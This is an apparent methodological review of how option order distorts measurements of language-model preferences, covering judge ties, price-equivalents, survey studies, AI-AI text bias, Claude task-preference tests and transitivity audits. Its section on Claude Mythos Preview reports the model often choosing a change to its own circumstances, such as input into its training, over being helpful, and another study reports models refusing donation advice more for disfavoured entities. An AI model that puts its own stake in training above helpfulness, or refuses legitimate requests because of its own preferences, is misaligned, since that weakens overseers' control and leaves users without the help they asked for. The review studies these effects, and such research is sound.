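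There is some evidence that the judge's ties reflect similarity between the summaries. Pairs that got "Equal" in both orders were more alike in wording and meaning than pairs on which the judge named winners, with a standardised difference of 0.38. When the judge was forced to choose, pairs whose winner changed with the order were hardly more alike than pairs whose winner stayed the same (0.11). This counts slightly against the view that choosing by position signals a tie, although all the summaries were so similar that the measure may have had little variation to detect.

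The best results came from combining the tie option with what the researchers call reflection. The judge first analyzed each summary separately, then compared the two on four criteria. This cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with judging by the criteria alone. But most of the agreement consisted of ties. The judges said "Equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked a consistent winner for only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner both times, it chose the same slot in 42% to 51% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

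A model's settings also affect how often it calls a tie. GPT-OSS-120b gave 12.7% "Equal" verdicts at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort on the same pairs. An experimenter who reads these as rates of indifference would conclude that raising the reasoning effort made the model less indifferent.

A question can offer ways out other than a tie, such as "None of the above". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reran some crisis scenarios with that option added. Models proposed something else 40 times, though most of the proposals were close to an option already on the list. In the 96 cases where they still chose a listed option, they made their usual choice 77% of the time. Some of the other 23% may be ordinary variation between runs.

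### Raising the price

A model might choose one option 100% of the time whether it prefers that option slightly or overwhelmingly. The experimenter can measure how strong the preference is by changing one option step by step until the choice switches, as with the car and the sum of money.

Buecheler and colleagues used this to measure how much sales phrases affect choices. They matched two products on price, rating and specifications, added a phrase to one of them, and raised that product's price in eight steps from 0% to 26%. At each step, the product appeared equally often in each slot. The phrase's "price-equivalent" is the extra price at which the product is chosen half the time.

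In GPT-4o, six phrases won at least 95% of the time at equal price, so a plain forced choice couldn't tell them apart, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures can also rank phrases in opposite orders. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of the time at equal price but lost its advantage when its product cost 1.6% more. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other product, won only 72% of the time at equal price but kept its advantage until its product cost 22.3% more.

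Across all phrases and prices, GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The bias looks mild here because the figure includes many easy trials in which one product was much more expensive. For phrases with a price-equivalent below 3%, GPT-4o chose the first option about 65% of the time.

Plotting how often the model chooses a product at each price, with a separate curve for each slot, shows the effect of position. If the model chooses by content alone, both curves fall as the price rises and cross 50% at the same price. If it always picks the first slot, one curve stays at 100% and the other at 0%, and their average is a flat 50% that looks like indifference at every price. GPT-4o falls between these cases. The phrase "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset 16.2% of the price when its product came first and 10.1% when it came second, so the phrase clearly had an effect of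 its own. For the low-stock phrase, the figures were 6.1% and 0.9%, so position accounts for most of the 6.1%.

A high price-equivalent doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price because it barely responds to price. This test therefore needs to be run alongside the one that offers identical products at different prices. The exact price-equivalent also depends on the wording of the task and the products compared. For the 10,000-customer phrase, it ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four wordings and from 10% to over 26% across six pairs of products.

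Value ladders can replace money as a scale where money makes no sense. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of their 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. A model that prefers a statement should prefer an improved version at least as much, so its win rate should never fall from one step to the next. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard on 25% to 54% of the win-rate curves without reasoning, and on 58% to 74% with reasoning.

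The standard is so strict that one changed answer out of 20 is enough to fail a curve. But a model that always picks the first slot passes every time, because its win rate is 50% at every step and a flat curve never falls. A ladder test therefore also has to check that the curve rises. Ajayi and colleagues add two measures of trend for related reasons, and these would show no trend for a flat curve.

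### Agreement between methods

A model can compare options in pairs, rank a whole list or score each option alone. These methods rarely put the options in the same positions, so an order effect in one won't normally produce the same ranking in another.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Five unnamed leading models compared 72 organisations or other entities in pairs. They also ranked 36 of these directly, with the list in a new random order each time. The direct rankings and those from the paired comparisons had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

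The second method, direct ranking of randomly ordered lists, matters because the first was slightly unbalanced. The first method showed each pair three times in one order and twice in the other, so a model that always picked the first option would have chosen the entity that usually came first 60% of the time. Depending on how the program ordered the pairs, this could have produced a stable ranking even if the model had no preferences. But that ranking couldn't have matched the direct rankings, because those lists were in random order.

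The same study also shows that agreement between methods doesn't prove a preference. As a control, the researchers asked the models to put the entities in alphabetical order, both by pairs and by direct ranking. The two methods agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.999, although alphabetical order isn't a preference. Agreement shows that a model applies the same rule twice, but the rule may come from the question. Outside the control, the study asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", which isn't a question about the model's own preferences.

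Scoring each answer separately is a good check on whether a forced choice has exaggerated a tiny difference, because separate scores have no first or second slot. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models score answers separately on a ten-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The average scores for the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, which was not significant, yet the models named winners in the pairs. Many questions with almost equal scores had unstable winners. However, separate scores can be too coarse to register a weak preference.

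*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checks whether a model's answers fit a single set of dollar values. It warns that a model that passes may still not value things as a person would, and recommends repeating the check with new items and prices before relying on a model's numbers in a new field.

### Prediction of later behaviour

If a preference is more than a way of answering questionnaires, it should show up when the model does something else. Slama and colleagues tested this in separate conversations, without telling the models to act on their preferences:

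| Later task | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlation with the preference scores of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five |
| Answering reading questions, with prize money going to an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear difference in two |
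| Multi-step research and computer security tasks, with money going to an entity | No significant difference in any model |

The donation results are strong, but the donation question is close to the original one. A model that thinks an entity does the most good will naturally recommend donating to it, whether or not it has a preference. The first row also used the same unbalanced pairs as the preference test, so the same position habit could have affected both tests and raised that correlation. The $100,000 task avoids this because its list was in random order.

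The reading questions are a harder test because the entity is irrelevant to the answer. The effect almost vanished on these questions. In the model with the clearest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The multi-step tasks used only ten entities per model, which could be too few to detect an effect this small.

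Failure to predict behavior doesn't disprove a preference either. A person may prefer one charity and still work equally hard for another, and developers train models to help whatever their preferences. Slama and colleagues mention this, along with the possibility that the rankings are shallow associations from the training text.

### Representations inside the model

With an open model, researchers can look for a preference in the network's internal activity. In an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B, researchers fitted scores to the model's choices between pairs drawn from 10,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's score from the model's activity as it read that task alone.

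This design has an advantage for our question because a single task has no slot. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the fitted scores. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training, the correlation was still 0.82, so the probe had learned more than which topics the model likes.

They also tried to change the preferences with instructions such as "you hate cheese". The probe's readings moved with the choices, with a correlation of 0.95 on tasks about the topic. They then increased the activity along the probe's direction while the model read one task and decreased it while the model read the other. This shifted the model's choices by about 17% on pairs where it had been undecided, while random directions had no effect. So the direction has some causal influence on what the model chooses.

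The probe's direction may still represent something other than preference. One reader suggested that the probe detects which text is likely to appear in the answer, which would also predict choices and influence them. A version of Gemma without the later training that turns it into an assistant gave a correlation of 0.63 on held-out topics, though it is doubtful whether such a model has preferences of its own. When the model played a sadist, whose choices favoured harmful requests, the original probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.16 with the new scores. If the direction simply encoded the model's current preferences, the predictions should have followed the change.

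### A combined protocol

Suppose a study compares 1,000 pairs at temperature 0. The steps below are ordered roughly from fewest model calls to most, and the call counts are approximate. If each question has three or more options, the study would rotate every option through every position instead of swapping two.

| Step | Extra calls | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw new random labels for every prompt | None | A liking for one letter or number as the source of the ranking |
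| 2. Add 50 identical and 50 plainly worse pairs, in both orders | 200 | A model that ignores the options altogether |
| 3. Reverse the question on 200 pairs, in both orders, and paraphrase it on the same pairs | 800 | A habit of naming the more familiar or striking option |
| 4. Offer a tie on 200 pairs, in both orders | 400 | Preferences that appear only because the model had to name a winner |
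| 5. Show all pairs in both orders | 1,000 | A constant slot effect as the source of the ranking |
| 6. Score or rank the options by a second method | 1,000 or more | A ranking that exists only in pairwise questions |
| 7. Improve one option in eight steps on 50 pairs, ten times in each order at temperature 1 | 8,000 | Mistaking a slight preference for a strong one, or a slot effect for indifference |
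| 8. Test whether the scores predict behaviour in an unrelated task | Tens of thousands | A preference that affects only answers to questions about preferences |
| 9. Train a probe on single options and push the activity along its direction | Access to the model's weights | An internal signal that accompanies the choice but has no influence on it |

Someone who can afford only one of these should take step 5.

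## Which published findings about model preferences hold up when order is controlled?

Few published studies use all of these controls, but many report enough for a rough estimate of how much a finding depends on option order. Findings of strong preferences usually hold up when order is controlled. Estimates of a preference's strength and claims about nearly equal options are much less reliable.

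| Published finding | How the experimenters handled order | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Models' survey answers resemble those of particular groups of people | One fixed order | Very little for the older models, though newer ones do favour some answers |
| Models prefer text by models to text by people | Both orders | The finding, which position bias probably made look weaker than it was |
| Each model prefers its own text | Both orders | No clear evidence in the same data |
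| Claude models prefer harmless tasks to harmful ones | Not reported for the main ranking | The finding, since position bias is an unlikely cause |
| A model's choices follow a single ranking | Both orders | A useful approximation that fails stricter tests |

### Whose opinions do survey answers reflect?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. Base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants, seemed closest to the views of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Training on human feedback seemed to move models towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy groups.

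Researchers usually list a survey's answers in their original order, label them A, B, C and so on, and read off the probability the model gives each letter. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 questions from a US census survey. They first kept the original order, then averaged each model's answers over every possible order, or over a sample of them when there were too many to test.

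In the original order, the spread of a model's answers depended far more on the model than on the question. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, yet a given model's answers were about equally spread on both questions. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer chose "A" most of the time. They still leaned towards "A" when the researchers moved that letter elsewhere in the list, so at least part of the leaning was label bias. When the researchers averaged over orders, base models gave roughly equal probability to every answer to a question.

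A near-even spread also determines which groups a model seems to represent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answers $R$ and a group's answers $C$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match:

$$\mathrm{KL}(R \,\|\, C) = \sum_x R(x)\,\ln\frac{R(x)}{C(x)}$$

If a model always answers "A" to a yes-or-no question, its answers averaged over both orders are 50% yes and 50% no. Its distance is 0.005 from a group that splits 55 to 45, and 0.51 from a group that splits 90 to 10. The model seems to be about a hundred times closer to the first group, although its answers don't depend on the question.

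The earlier polls showed this pattern. Answers were spread most evenly among moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and least evenly among widowed people and those over 65, whom the models seemed to represent badly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that order and label effects also explain the models' apparent shift towards liberal and wealthy groups after training on human feedback.

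These results undermine the claims about which groups the models represented, but an even spread after averaging isn't evidence of balanced opinions. The census questions are a poor test of opinion, because a language model has no sex or health insurance. Models trained as assistants responded more to the question, even after averaging, but their answers still weren't much like the public's. GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

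Evidence from newer studies is mixed, and the worst results come from a small model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with about 3.5 billion parameters, to imitate the survey answers of demographic groups. Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of the distance between "agree" and "neutral" on a five-point question. Reversing the scale also affected the answers in *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, but the study's summary measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584.

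*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether models give in to a user's opinion on moral and arithmetic questions. It found a detectable effect of option order in 20 of 90 tests, and most of those 20 involved GPT-5 mini. The model leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but towards the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Correcting for the bias measured in one answer format could therefore make it worse in another.

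Some newer models still favor certain answers when order is balanced. In Rahman and Salam's cultural dilemmas, 17 models chose the Nordic answer about twice as often as chance would predict, even though every answer appeared equally often in every position. But to claim that a model represents a particular group, a researcher still has to show that the model's answers are closer to that group's than to an even spread.

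### A taste for text written by AI

*AI–AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reported that language models prefer text written by language models. Five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person, and each model saw every pair in both orders. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

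Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt these results from the published counts and looked at the effect of order. The first description's share of choices was recorded for only 27 runs, where it ranged from 10.9% to 92.3%. Order decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

Each pair appeared in both orders, so a pair decided by order counted as one win for each text and pulled the result towards 50%. For example, Llama 3.1 70B chose product descriptions it had written itself over human ones only 63% of the time. Order decided 72% of those pairs, which contributed 36 of the 63 percentage points. The other 27 points came from the remaining 28% of pairs, so when order didn't decide the choice, Llama almost always picked its own description.

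Position bias can't explain the preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, and the true preference may well be stronger than the measured 77% to 95%. The film results are less reliable where a model often failed to answer, because the design doesn't balance out the order effect if failures are more common in one order than in the other. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs, with 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers out of 500. As the invalid answers increased, the share won by GPT-4's text rose from 54% to 66% and then 70%.

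The same data can also show whether each model has a special liking for its own text. This is a separate question, because a model could prefer GPT-4's descriptions to human ones simply because GPT-4 writes in a style that all models favour. Żatuchin described the share of choices won by writer $i$ with selector $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the general appeal of the writer's text, and $b_j$ is the selector's general leaning towards model-written text. The term $\gamma$ applies only when the writer and the selector are the same model, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. With five writers and five selectors, $\gamma$ is simply the average of the five own-model results minus the average of the other 20:

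| Texts | Chose own model's text over a person's | Chose another model's text over a person's | Own-model premium (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |

Żatuchin calculated the p-values by reassigning which selector was treated as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways and counting how often the premium was at least as large as the one observed. Over all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would detect a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

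The results for different combinations of writer and selector varied about four times more than they would if every choice were independent. A regression that treated the individual choices as independent therefore greatly overstated the certainty of its result. It put the own-model premium 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Order also made two models appear to have preferences about their own text. Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than those of other models, while Mixtral 8x22B appeared to favour its own by 12 points. After Żatuchin removed the items decided by order, the differences shrank to 2 points for Llama and 0.2 points for Mixtral, both in favour of their own text. Order happened to decide far more of Llama's choices when the model-written text was its own. Only four combinations of selector and text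 type had the records needed for this comparison, so it can't rule out similar distortions elsewhere.

Tan and colleagues (2024) did find a clear own-model premium when models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. But a passage that a model wrote itself will usually agree with what that model already believes. The premium may reflect agreement with the content more than a liking for the style. Żatuchin's results come from five models released by the end of 2024, and newer ones could behave differently. (Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a commercial interest in the question.)

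### Which tasks do Claude models prefer?

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred harmless tasks to harmful ones, and had weaker preferences for free choice over assigned tasks and for easy tasks over hard ones. Later cards use larger sets of tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranked 3,640 tasks using a 50-round tournament. In a second test, it varied one property of a task at a time, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and measured how often the model chose that task over tasks from a fixed reference set.

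The card's section on task preferences doesn't report which option came first or whether each pair appeared in both orders. Anthropic may have balanced the order without mentioning it, so the omission isn't evidence of a fault. We can still ask which results position bias could have produced if the order had been random or fixed rather than balanced.

Position bias is a very unlikely explanation for the preference against harmful tasks. Suppose each task appeared in one comparison in each of 50 rounds, in random order. A model that always picked the first slot would choose each task about 25 times, and the most frequently chosen task about 37 times by chance. The lowest-ranked tasks would be a random mixture. Instead, they involved sabotage, harassment, manipulation and revenge, and earlier Claude models ranked the same kinds of task lowest.

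The findings from comparisons with reference tasks probably hold up even if the varied task always came first. Suppose that making a task more harmful changes its lead over a reference task from 1 logit to 0 and then to −1. Without an order effect, its win rate falls from 73% to 50% to 27%. If coming first adds 1 logit to the lead, the win rate falls from 88% to 73% to 50%. Each win rate is too high, but the rates still fall as the task becomes more harmful.

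A constant position bias can't reverse the direction of such a trend, but a bias that depends on the quality of the options could exaggerate or weaken it. Yin and colleagues found this kind of bias with colours and résumés. It matters most for small effects, such as Mythos 5.1's slight preferences for difficult tasks and for choosing its own methods. To judge these effects, a reader would need to see the results in each order.

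Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one test in more detail. The model had to choose between a change to its own circumstances, such as some input into its training, and a situation in which it was helpful or avoided harm. The researchers asked about each choice 30 times, varying the wording and order. They reported a flip rate, which is how often the model's answer differed from its most common answer to that choice. Mythos Preview's flip rate was 8%, and the rates for all other models tested were below 24%.

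The flip rate gives an upper bound on position bias. If the two orders were equally common among the 30 prompts, a choice that depended only on order would split 15 to 15, a flip rate of 50%. Mythos Preview's average flip rate of 8% would then mean that order decided at most about 16% of its choices. For a model with a flip rate close to 24%, the bound is nearly half. The actual shares are probably lower, since wording changes must have caused some of the flips.

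Framing had a larger effect on these results. When the prompt didn't mention Anthropic's welfare team, Mythos Preview chose the change to its circumstances over minor helpfulness 59% of the time. For the prompt that did mention the team, the card gives both 83% and 91%. The pattern for the other models suggests that 83% is right and that 91% belongs to another framing, which added a note about training. The models kept the same rank order under every framing, which supports the claim that Mythos Preview was more willing than older models to make such trades, but a figure like 83% depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

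Eleos AI Research, an independent group that studies AI welfare, also assessed Mythos Preview. The model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November 2026 system card for the next Claude models, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

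An independent replication used twelve tasks based on the Claude 4 card, including harmful tasks, harmless ones, "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experimenter tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with five wordings of the question and two answer formats. In the first, the models could write freely, and another model identified which task they had picked. In the second, they had to return one of the two options in a fixed data structure.

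Bradley-Terry scores put each task above or below "Do nothing", which had a score of zero. Every task was on the same side of zero for both models and in both formats, but the scores often differed in size, sometimes by more than chance would explain. Part of the difference arose because models that could write freely often declined to choose between two tasks they disliked, which left much less data about those tasks. Free writing also gave the models more room to reason.

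The published summary of this replication doesn't report the order of the options either. The omission matters more for Haiku, which strongly favoured the first of two baby names in the experiment by Blumer and colleagues. Position bias can't explain the refusals, though, because a model that always picks the first slot would never refuse. It could explain part of the difference between the formats if Haiku favoured the first slot more in one of them, as GPT-5 mini did in the sycophancy tests.

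The experimenter also had the models choose between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's score correlated with the sum of its two tasks' scores, as expected if the scores measure how much a model values each task, but the match was far from perfect. For GPT-5 mini, a straight-line fit predicted scores that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of tasks it was more neutral about. Haiku preferred many single tasks to "Do nothing", but it preferred "Do nothing" to sequences of those same tasks.

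### Do the choices follow one ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* that larger models' choices are coherent enough for a single set of scores to describe them. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test. If all the choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, and X beats Y and Y beats Z at least half the time each, then X should beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They measured the average shortfall from this standard and subtracted the shortfall expected by chance under a single ranking.

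The test was repeated separately for each combination of four wordings and two orders, to check whether order or wording caused the violations. In every combination, all seven models violated the standard on all four sets of questions by more than chance would explain. The typical excess shortfall ranged from a trivial 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to a substantial 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

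But fixing the order doesn't remove the effect of position. In these tests, "fixed order" means that the option with the lower list number always takes the same slot, so a push towards that slot still helps the lower-numbered option in every pair. Even a model with a perfectly consistent ranking can then produce a cycle. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the first slot adds 1 logit:

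| Result | Lower number first | Higher number first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 beats 1 | 45% | 86% | 65% |
| 3 beats 2 | 45% | 86% | 65% |
| 3 beats 1 | 65% | 93% | 79% |

The model ranks option 3 above 2 and 2 above 1 throughout. But when the lower number comes first, 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3, and 3 usually beats 1. These options form no cycle when the higher number comes first, but three options whose scores fall as their numbers rise could. A long list in no particular order will contain both kinds of triple, so cycles in both fixed orders don't rule out a single ranking combined with a constant bias toward the option shown first.

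The researchers' main test is better evidence on this point because it pools both orders. As the last column shows, a model with one ranking and a constant position bias then meets the standard, yet nearly all combinations of model and question set still failed. However, the main test also pools the four wordings, and a model might rank the options differently under each. Averaging the two orders within each wording would address both problems, but the published table of controls covers only the fixed orders.

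The questions about city populations provide another check. The researchers selected the cities from largest to smallest, so a lower list number means a larger city if the numbering follows that order. If a model mostly knows the populations, a constant push should then cause many violations in one of the two fixed orders and hardly any in the other. The models showed excess violations in both, although some of the excesses were very small. A constant push is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A push that varies between pairs could still account for some of the violations, even after pooling, because it would pull some shares closer to 50% than others.

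The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. But for Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking fit best on three of the four question sets, even though the model's choices violated the standard there too. Something other than a mixture must have caused those violations.

The models also violated the standard on questions of fact. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices put it third on the list of 50 cities, and the main one put it 41st. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated the standard, compared with 5.7% overall. These results don't show that the model has no information about city sizes, just as some intransitive choices between tasks or values don't show that a model has no preferences about them.

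### Dollar values that don't add up

The July 2026 audit *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* uses sums of money to test whether models' judgments are coherent. Six models estimated what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, so the audit measured the models' judgments about someone else's preferences, not their own. One kind of question asked for the highest price the person would pay for a single item. Another described offers A and B and asked how much B's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

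If the answers come from one set of dollar values, they should pass two checks. The stated difference between offers A and C should equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The stated difference between two offers should also match the difference between the prices given for the two items separately, after allowing for their listed prices. The researchers asked each question 15 times and counted the cases in which the average answers disagreed by more than chance would explain.

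Claude Opus 4.8 failed 66 of 96 path checks and 41 of 48 checks between the two kinds of question. Every model failed the overall test of whether its answers fit a single set of values. But the failures were often small in money terms. The values that best fit all of Opus's answers left a typical error of 1.6% of the price for apartments, 4.6% for flights and 19.9% for hotels.

The disagreements also seldom changed which offer ranked higher. For Opus, the two estimates clearly favoured opposite offers in 4 of the 96 path checks and 6 of the 48 checks between question types. The other five models had at most 2 such reversals in the path checks and 5 in the checks between question types.

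The audit doesn't report a test with the two offers swapped, and an order effect could cause both kinds of failure. Suppose a model always overvalues by $10 whichever offer is labeled B. If the true difference between two offers is $50, its direct answer is $60. If the comparison goes through a third offer, with true differences of $30 and $20, its answers are $40 and $30, which add up to $70. The prices for the separate items still give the correct $50. The path check therefore fails by $10 ($70 against $60), and so does the comparison between the two kinds of question ($60 against $50).

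Another test in the audit suggests that a constant bias of this kind is not the main cause. Such a bias would add another $10 of error with every extra step on the path, so a path with 16 steps should produce 15 times the error of a path with two. Across four such paths, Opus's average error only tripled, from 5.7% to 17.1% of the price. Asking each question again with the offers swapped would measure the order effect directly, because the two answers should be equal in size and opposite in sign if order has no effect.
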